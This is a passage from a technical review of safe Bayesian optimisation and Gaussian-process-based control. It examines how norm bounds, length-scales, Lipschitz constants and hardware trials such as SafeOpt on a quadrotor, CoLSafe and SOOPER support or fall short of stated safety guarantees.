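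Two details of the 2025 paper also weaken the guarantee. The proof uses the smallest estimate of B found so far, so one estimate that is too low affects the rest of the run. The printed formula for β uses a noise setting of 0.01 where the regression formulas use 0.01², which makes the noise part of β more than ten times too small.

The method can still be better than guessing B. On an example function with norm 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when B was 1 and did not find the optimum in time when B was 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. In another example, SafeOpt could not certify any setting when B was five times too large. The new algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measurements. This helps because a function is often steepest where the system is unsafe, and such a region can dominate the global norm even if the system never goes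 there. For example, in the system x′ = ax, a controller that changes a from 0.9999 to 1.0001 turns slow convergence into exponential growth.

### Estimating the norm from dense samples

Wenzel and colleagues avoid a prior by sampling the function on finer and finer grids. The norm of the interpolating function rises with each refinement. If the true function is in the RKHS, this norm approaches the true function's norm from below; otherwise it grows without bound. They prove that for Matérn-like kernels the gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing, as long as the function is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires. Their first algorithm fits a curve of this form to the observed norms and uses the curve's limit as the estimate. Their second algorithm aims for an upper bound on the true norm by bounding the sum of all future increases.

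For sin(2πx) with ν = 5/2, the two estimates were 64.73 and 65.03, and the true norm was 64.69. The paper states that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound when the true norm was known, but its table includes an estimate of 4.49873 that is slightly below the true norm of 4.49880.

This approach adds the assumption of extra smoothness. Without it, a spike between the finest grid points could make the norm much larger than the estimate from the fitted curve. Wenzel and colleagues call their algorithms heuristic to some extent, because the algorithms apply a result about infinitely fine grids to a finite one. The theory also excludes the squared exponential kernel, for which the necessary results do not yet exist.

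The samples must be noise-free and safe to collect across the whole domain. A robot that is still exploring cannot provide them, because it would have to visit the states it is trying to avoid. The method is more useful for functions that a computer can evaluate, such as the control law of a predictive controller that an engineer wants to replace with a faster approximation. In a test on the controller for a simulated chemical reactor, the estimated norm was 46.0, and the resulting error bound held at every point of a 100 × 100 grid. Even for such functions, the number of inputs limits the method. The tests with two inputs used up to 81 points along each axis, or 6,561 in total, and three inputs at the same density would require about 531,000.

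### When the length-scale is unknown

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, deal with the kernel instead of the norm. They assume g is a draw from a GP whose hyperparameters are random, with a prior that the engineer chooses. They use the data to calculate a range that contains the true length-scale with high posterior probability. They build the band from the standard deviation for the shortest length-scale in this range, ℓ₁, because uncertainty grows faster away from the data when the length-scale is shorter.

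To cover every length-scale up to the longest, ℓ₂, the theorem multiplies this standard deviation by

√(ℓ₂/ℓ₁) × (β + 2|y|/s)

for one input, where |y| is the ordinary length of the list of measurements. The second term allows for the fact that a different length-scale would also have given a different posterior mean. It can be very large. With length-scales between 0.5 and 2, 100 measurements of size 0.5, s = 0.1 and β = 6, the factor is 212.

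Capone and colleagues consider such values impractical, so their experiments used a fixed factor (1.4 by the formula in the paper) for all methods. They tested how often new measurements fell outside the band. For the seven-joint hydraulic arm, the ordinary GP band failed at 98 per cent of the test points with 850 training points and at 97 per cent with 10,000. Their band failed at 8 per cent and 1 per cent. On house-price data, it failed at 35 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the ordinary band. Some of these failures may be due to noise, because the test compares noisy measurements with a band meant to contain only the underlying function. The experiments show that a shorter length-scale helps a lot, but they do not test whether the band holds with the probability stated in the theorem.

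The prior on the hyperparameters has no direct frequentist counterpart, which Capone and colleagues see as a strong argument for the Bayesian approach. However, for the kernels they consider, replacing the true length-scale ℓ with a shorter one, ℓ₁, multiplies the norm of a function of one input by at most √(ℓ/ℓ₁). An engineer who is sure of the range in which the length-scale lies can therefore run the frequentist regression with the shortest length-scale in that range and increase B accordingly. With three inputs, and a longest length-scale twice the shortest for each, B rises by a factor of 2.8. The engineer still needs a valid B for the true length-scale.

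### Safety from a Lipschitz constant

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on B at all. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), uses just two numbers to decide what is safe: a Lipschitz constant L for the unknown score and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a trial at x with measured score y, LoSBO adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L|x − x′|

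is at or above the safety threshold. This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E in place of the lower band edge. The proof takes one line. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance.

If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty. LoSBO uses the GP only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel or a small β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. In the SafeOpt comparison above, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, almost always started exploring and performed best. However, LoSBO lacks a proof that it will explore enough, because SafeOpt's proof requires the same band for exploration and safety.

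In the comparison, LoSBO used a valid Lipschitz constant, calculated from the true function with a 10 per cent margin, so the results do not show what happens if L is too low. Data cannot provide an upper limit on L either, since a steep spike may lie between any two measurements. Tokmak and colleagues object that both L and the noise limit are usually unknown and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. Their point about estimation is fair, but L has a physical meaning that the RKHS norm lacks, so an engineer can reason about it, for example by considering how much a contact force changes per millimetre. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. Assuming a noise limit E is stronger than assuming sub-Gaussian noise, because it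 excludes even Gaussian noise.

The same reasoning gives a Lipschitz band for unknown dynamics, in which g(z) is within E + L|z − zᵢ| of every measurement yᵢ. In the example with ten far-apart measurements and noise of at most 0.1, its half-width at a measured input is 0.1, compared with 1.7 for the GP band with B = 10. Between measurements, the Lipschitz band does not use smoothness and can be wider than the GP band. With a = ℓ = 1, a norm of at most 10 implies L = 10. Halfway between two measurements half a length-scale apart, the Lipschitz half-width is then 2.6, compared with 1.2 for the GP band based on these two measurements. If physics limits L to 1, the Lipschitz half-width at that point is 0.35.

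## What have trials on real robots shown?

A real robot has delays, sensor errors and wear that a simulation may leave out, and nobody can look up its true dynamics to check the confidence band. Hardware trials can show whether the robot still does its task and stays within its limits. They are much weaker evidence about a stated failure probability, because each trial so far has involved only a few repetitions.

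### Fast learning without a certificate

Some of the earliest successes came from PILCO, the learning method that predicts the cost of a whole run by moment matching. On a real cart, it learned to swing up a pole and balance it from a handful of trials totalling 17.5 seconds of data. It also taught a $370 (approximately) robot arm to stack foam blocks using only a depth camera as a sensor. The arm was so loose that tapping its base made the gripper swing by about 2 centimetres. Each block needed its own controller and about ten five-second trials. The five controllers shared their first trial, so the total was 230 seconds.

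In both cases, a GP modelled the dynamics from one step to the next. PILCO limited the motor commands but put no constraint on the state, so there was no β and no certificate. Its cost function even rewarded uncertainty at times. The cost at distance D from the target is

1 − exp(−D²/2c²),

where c sets how close counts as near. The cost never exceeds 1, so hitting the end of a rail is no worse than any other large miss. Take c = 0.25 metres and a predicted position centred 1 metre from the target. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the expected cost is almost exactly 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, it is 0.91, because the system might end up near the target by luck. Far from the target, PILCO therefore prefers uncertain states, which helps it learn quickly but is the opposite of what a safety certificate requires.

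In *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application*, Amadio, Dalla Libera and colleagues (2021) replaced moment matching with simulated trajectories. They tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a rotating arm, and on a plate that tilts to position a ball. They point out that real robots often measure only positions and estimate velocities with filters, which add delay and distortion. Their method therefore applies the same filters to the simulated states when training the controller.

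Filters also affect whether the confidence band is valid, because its derivation assumes that the input of every measurement is known exactly and that the noise averages zero. If a robot accelerates at 5 metres per second squared and its filter lags by 20 milliseconds, the velocity estimate is wrong by 0.1 metres per second in the same direction every time, so more data would not average out the error.

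### Tuning a quadrotor with SafeOpt

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reported the first application of SafeOpt to a real robot, a small commercial quadrotor called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The drone had to move 1 metre sideways and stop. The algorithm chose two feedback gains from a grid of 10,000 combinations and scored each flight over five seconds. The GP modelled this score as a function of the gains, so the experiment did not test a dynamics model.

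A controller counted as safe if its score stayed above a threshold set slightly below the initial controller's score. (The printed formula puts the threshold above the initial controller's score, probably by mistake.) The threshold stands in for stability, since an unstable controller usually scores badly if the flight lasts long enough. In 30 flights, the algorithm never tried a pair of gains that scored below the threshold, and it found a controller with a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with a pair that makes the quadrotor unstable.

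Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the method to several constraints separate from the score. Separate constraints help because a controller with high gains may follow its path well on average but overshoot or require more than the motors can deliver. They tuned a nonlinear controller on the same quadrotor. Without the safety constraint, the algorithm searched a larger region and eventually tried an unsafe setting. They also tuned a controller for several flying speeds, using data from one speed to predict which settings were safe at another.

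The 2016 paper includes a safety theorem, but its experiments used β = 2 instead of the theorem's β. The paper describes this choice as roughly limiting the failure probability per trial, rather than over the whole search. The engineers also fixed the kernel's hyperparameters by hand before the first flight. Berkenkamp and colleagues justify this by noting that in Bayesian optimisation the model determines where to measure next, and refitting its hyperparameters to the resulting data can produce a confidence band that does not contain the true function.

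In the first experiment, β = 2 cannot have satisfied the frequentist theorem. The theorem's β is larger than the norm bound B, so B would have to be below 2. The prior standard deviation was 5 per cent of the initial controller's score, and a function with norm B cannot exceed B prior standard deviations. The score for every pair of gains on the grid would have to differ from the threshold by less than 10 per cent of the initial controller's score. But the grid deliberately included gains that were certain to cause a crash, which would almost certainly score much worse.

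### The values of β used in practice

Later projects chose larger constants. Fiedler and colleagues list β = 3 for GoSafe (Baumann and colleagues, 2021) and β = 4 for GoSafeOpt (Sukhija and colleagues, 2022). SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap between two safe regions. GoSafe addresses this limitation with a backup controller, and GoSafeOpt extends the approach to systems with more state variables, such as a robot arm.

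If the score were a draw from the GP prior, each constant would determine the probability that the true score is below the lower edge of the band. The table shows this probability for one setting and, using the union bound, for at least one of 30 settings.

| β | Used for | One setting | 30 settings, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SafeOpt on the quadrotor | 2.3% | 68% |
| 3 | GoSafe | 0.13% | 4% |
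| 4 | GoSafeOpt | 0.003% | 0.1% |

On this Bayesian reading, β = 4 would be quite cautious and β = 2 would guarantee very little over a whole search. Most settings score well above the threshold, so the actual risk is lower than these limits. On the frequentist reading, none of the constants has a fixed meaning, because the right β depends on the norm of the particular function. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant can work well in practice, and cite the successful robot trials as evidence. They object that an engineer cannot tune β on the robot, because the robot's safety during tuning depends on β. They also note that some robots can crash without damage. A few failures may then be acceptable, and an algorithm that learns from crashes may find a better controller than SafeOpt.

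Other hardware projects from the same decade also used GPs to model the dynamics. Ostafew and colleagues (2016) worked on off-road path tracking, Akametalu and colleagues (2014) on learning with reachable sets for a quadrotor, and Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2019) on predictive control of race cars. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the first two as methods that keep the system inside a safe set of states, which requires a sufficiently accurate model and uncertainty estimate from the start. SafeOpt does not need these, but it learns only a single score from each trial, whereas a dynamics model learns from every time step.

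Scampicchio and colleagues reviewed predictive control with GPs and described many successful applications but also many open theoretical questions. The hardware results therefore do not show whether the controllers satisfy the theorems, and a good record on a robot is not enough to justify a stated probability of safety.

### A robot arm without a Gaussian process

SafeOpt also slows down as data accumulate, because GP regression factorises a growing matrix. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the GP with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe, otherwise follows SafeOpt's procedure for expanding the safe set.

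CoLSafe's error bound needs no RKHS norm. If only measurements within a distance λ of a setting count towards its average, and the true function has Lipschitz constant L, then each of those measurements is off by at most Lλ plus noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the average is therefore at most

Lλ + (2R/κ)√(κ ln(m√(1 + κ)/δ))

for every one of m settings and after every trial. Here R is the noise scale, and κ is the total weight of the nearby measurements, which has to be above 1 for this version of the formula. More measurements shrink the second term but not the first. With the experiment's L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, the bound can never fall below 0.875. A smaller λ reduces this minimum, but then fewer measurements count towards each average.

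In a simulation with 410 trials, SafeOpt took about an hour on a laptop to choose the last setting, while CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds. CoLSafe's safe set grew faster at first but had stopped growing by trial 60. SafeOpt's kept growing and ended up larger, so CoLSafe's final result was more conservative.

The hardware test used a Franka robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. CoLSafe tuned three factors that scaled the stiffness of the manufacturer's controller in three directions, starting from the manufacturer's values. It had no failures, and its reward rose faster than SafeOpt's. The text does not state the total number of trials, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

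The theorem behind CoLSafe requires a known Lipschitz constant, which data alone cannot provide. Baumann and colleagues set the constant to 1.75 without deriving it from the arm's physics, and they leave estimating it from data to future work.

### SOOPER on a race car

The most recent of these trials again uses learned dynamics. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy that already works. This prior policy may come from a simulator or recorded data. SOOPER trains a second policy to do better and returns control to the prior policy whenever the second one seems too risky.

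Each state and input has a cost, for example for a collision, and d is the budget for the expected total cost of a run. Future costs count slightly less, by a factor γ per step. At step t, the second policy proposes an input u in state x, and SOOPER allows it only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ Q(x, u) < d.

Q is a pessimistic prediction of the cost of applying u once and following the prior policy from then on. SOOPER calculates it by simulating the mean of the learned model and adding λσ to the cost of every step, where λ now sets the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 5, the car has already accumulated a cost of 2, the predicted further cost is 1.5 and the uncertainty penalty is 2 (ignoring γ). The total of 5.5 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. When further data have reduced the penalty to 0.5, the total is 4 and SOOPER allows the input.

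The second policy trains inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and its final reward is a low estimate of what the prior policy would have gone on to earn. So the second policy learns to avoid handing over wherever it can safely earn more. SOOPER also rewards visits to states where the model is uncertain, which makes the data more informative. In simulations, the prior policy had to intervene less often as training went on. When simulated runs did not end at a handover, costs stayed high.

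The hardware test resembled the race-car trial by Vignola and colleagues. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and the controller again ran 60 times a second. The prior policy came from a physics simulator, and training continued on the car. Over five random seeds, the reward rose to roughly twice that of the prior policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

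In a second test, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded transitions of the real car, or about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second (the paper gives roughly ten). Over another five seeds, SOOPER again improved the reward and kept the average cost within its limit. These are strong results for a fast car that learns while driving, and they show that SOOPER can work with either kind of prior policy.

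The car could touch a tyre without breaking the limit. Each collision added the car's kinetic energy to a total, so a gentle touch added much less than a fast crash. Leaving the permitted area also added to the total. The limit applied only to the expected total, so a few runs could still end in a crash. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability guarantees for particular states as an open problem.

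### How far SOOPER's theorem applies to the car

The theory assumes that the dynamics have a known RKHS norm bound and known Lipschitz constants, and that the noise is Gaussian. It also specifies the uncertainty penalty:

λ = C (γ/(1 − γ)) (1 + √n) β/s,

where C is the largest cost of one step (or the bound on the kernel, if that is larger), n is the number of state variables and s is the standard deviation of the process noise. For C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 17 and s = 0.1, λ is about 50,000. The total cost of a run can never exceed 100 in this example, but an uncertainty of only 0.0001 at every step would add about 500 to the predicted cost. The prior policy would then always stay in control. A practical version has to use a much smaller penalty, and in their simulations, Wendl and colleagues vary λ as an adjustable setting. Larger values made the method safer, and smaller ones improved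 its performance.

The implementation also has no GP, so this trial, like the one by Vignola and colleagues, did not test a GP confidence band. Several neural networks learn the dynamics, and the spread of their predictions serves as σ. A GP would have been less practical, because one exact factorisation with 25,000 transitions takes about 2.6 trillion operations, and in another experiment SOOPER had to learn from camera images. The safety theorem would cover a neural ensemble if its band contained the true dynamics, but nothing in the theory shows that it does. Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, particularly in states that the data don't cover. Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice.

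The theorem has another problem, which even a perfect model would not fix. Its conclusion is that the expected cost stays within the budget, but the rule checks each run separately and can exceed the budget on average. Suppose the budget is 0.2. Half of all runs start where the prior policy has zero cost, and the other half start where its cost is 0.38. Its average cost is 0.19, which is within the budget, as the theorem requires. In the easy runs, SOOPER lets the second policy incur a cost of almost 0.2. In the hard runs, the prior policy takes over immediately, but the cost is still 0.38. The average can therefore reach about 0.29. Process noise can have the same effect by making costs differ between runs after they start. The rule keeps every run within the budget if nothing is random, the predictions are never too low and the prior policy is within the budget from every starting state.

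A second theorem shows that SOOPER eventually performs nearly as well as the best safe policy. It bounds the total reward lost over N runs by a multiple of γ_N^(7/2)√N, where γ_N is the maximum information gain. This bound proves that the average loss vanishes only if γ_N grows very slowly, as it does with a squared exponential kernel. With a Matérn kernel and the best known growth rate, given in the earlier sections, the smoothness parameter ν must be more than three times the number of inputs. A pendulum with three inputs would need ν above 9, far above the usual choices of 3/2 and 5/2.

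### What a handful of clean runs can show

The table compares the trials described in detail above. "Clean" means that the robot met the stated constraint, which differs from trial to trial.

| Trial | What the model learned | Data from the robot | β or its replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO, cart and pole | Dynamics (GP) | 17.5 seconds | None | Learned the task, no state constraint |
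| PILCO, block stacking | Dynamics (GP) | 230 seconds | None | Learned the task, no state constraint |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, quadrotor | Score of two gains (GP) | 30 flights of 5 seconds | β = 2 | One clean search |
| Baumann and colleagues, robot arm | Scores of three gains (local average) | Total not stated | Lipschitz constant | No failures |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car | Dynamics (neural ensemble) | Two tests with five seeds each | Uncertainty penalty | Average cost within the limit |

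If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5 per cent.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Five runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of almost one in two, though they don't make such a high rate likely. For large n, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that a method is ten times more reliable takes ten times as many runs.

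The quadrotor's 30 flights were not independent, because they all relied on the same growing data set and the same GP, so an early misleading measurement could have affected many later choices. Independent flights would have given an upper limit of 9.5 per cent. The theorem's δ is the probability that anything goes wrong during the whole search, so the experiment counts as only one search without a violation, which gives an upper limit of 95 per cent. To confirm δ = 0.01, an engineer would have to repeat the search 299 times without a violation. At 150 seconds of flying per search, this would take about 12.5 hours in the air, which is a lot of work for a small drone but possible.

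Repeating the search on one drone would match the frequentist reading, but the result would not necessarily apply to a second drone with a different payload. Testing a product line would require many drones as well as many searches.

SOOPER's constraint limits the average cost, so counting clean runs doesn't quite test it. With five seeds and roughly Gaussian averages, the measured mean cost must be at least 2.1 standard errors below the limit to give 95 per cent confidence that the true mean is below it. If the measured mean is only one standard error below, the confidence is about 81 per cent. Rare crashes make these figures unreliable. If a serious crash happened in one run out of 20, five runs would include no crash 77 per cent of the time, and both the mean and the standard error would then be misleadingly small.

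Small trials are more useful for comparisons. If an unprotected controller failed in all of five runs and a protected one in none of five, the probability of that split arising by chance would be 1 in 252. With four failures against none, it would be about 2.4 per cent, and with three against none, 8.3 per cent. Five runs of each controller can therefore show that a safeguard has a large effect, but only if the task is dangerous enough for the unprotected controller to fail most of the time.

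An engineer can also learn much more from each run by checking the band directly. At 60 steps per second, one minute of driving gives 3,600 comparisons between the measured next state and the predicted one. If the difference exceeds βσ by more than the noise can explain, the band is wrong at that state, even if the car never came near an obstacle. Consecutive steps are not independent, and the test covers only the states that the car visits. But it checks the assumption that the certificate depends on, and it can reveal a faulty model before an accident happens.
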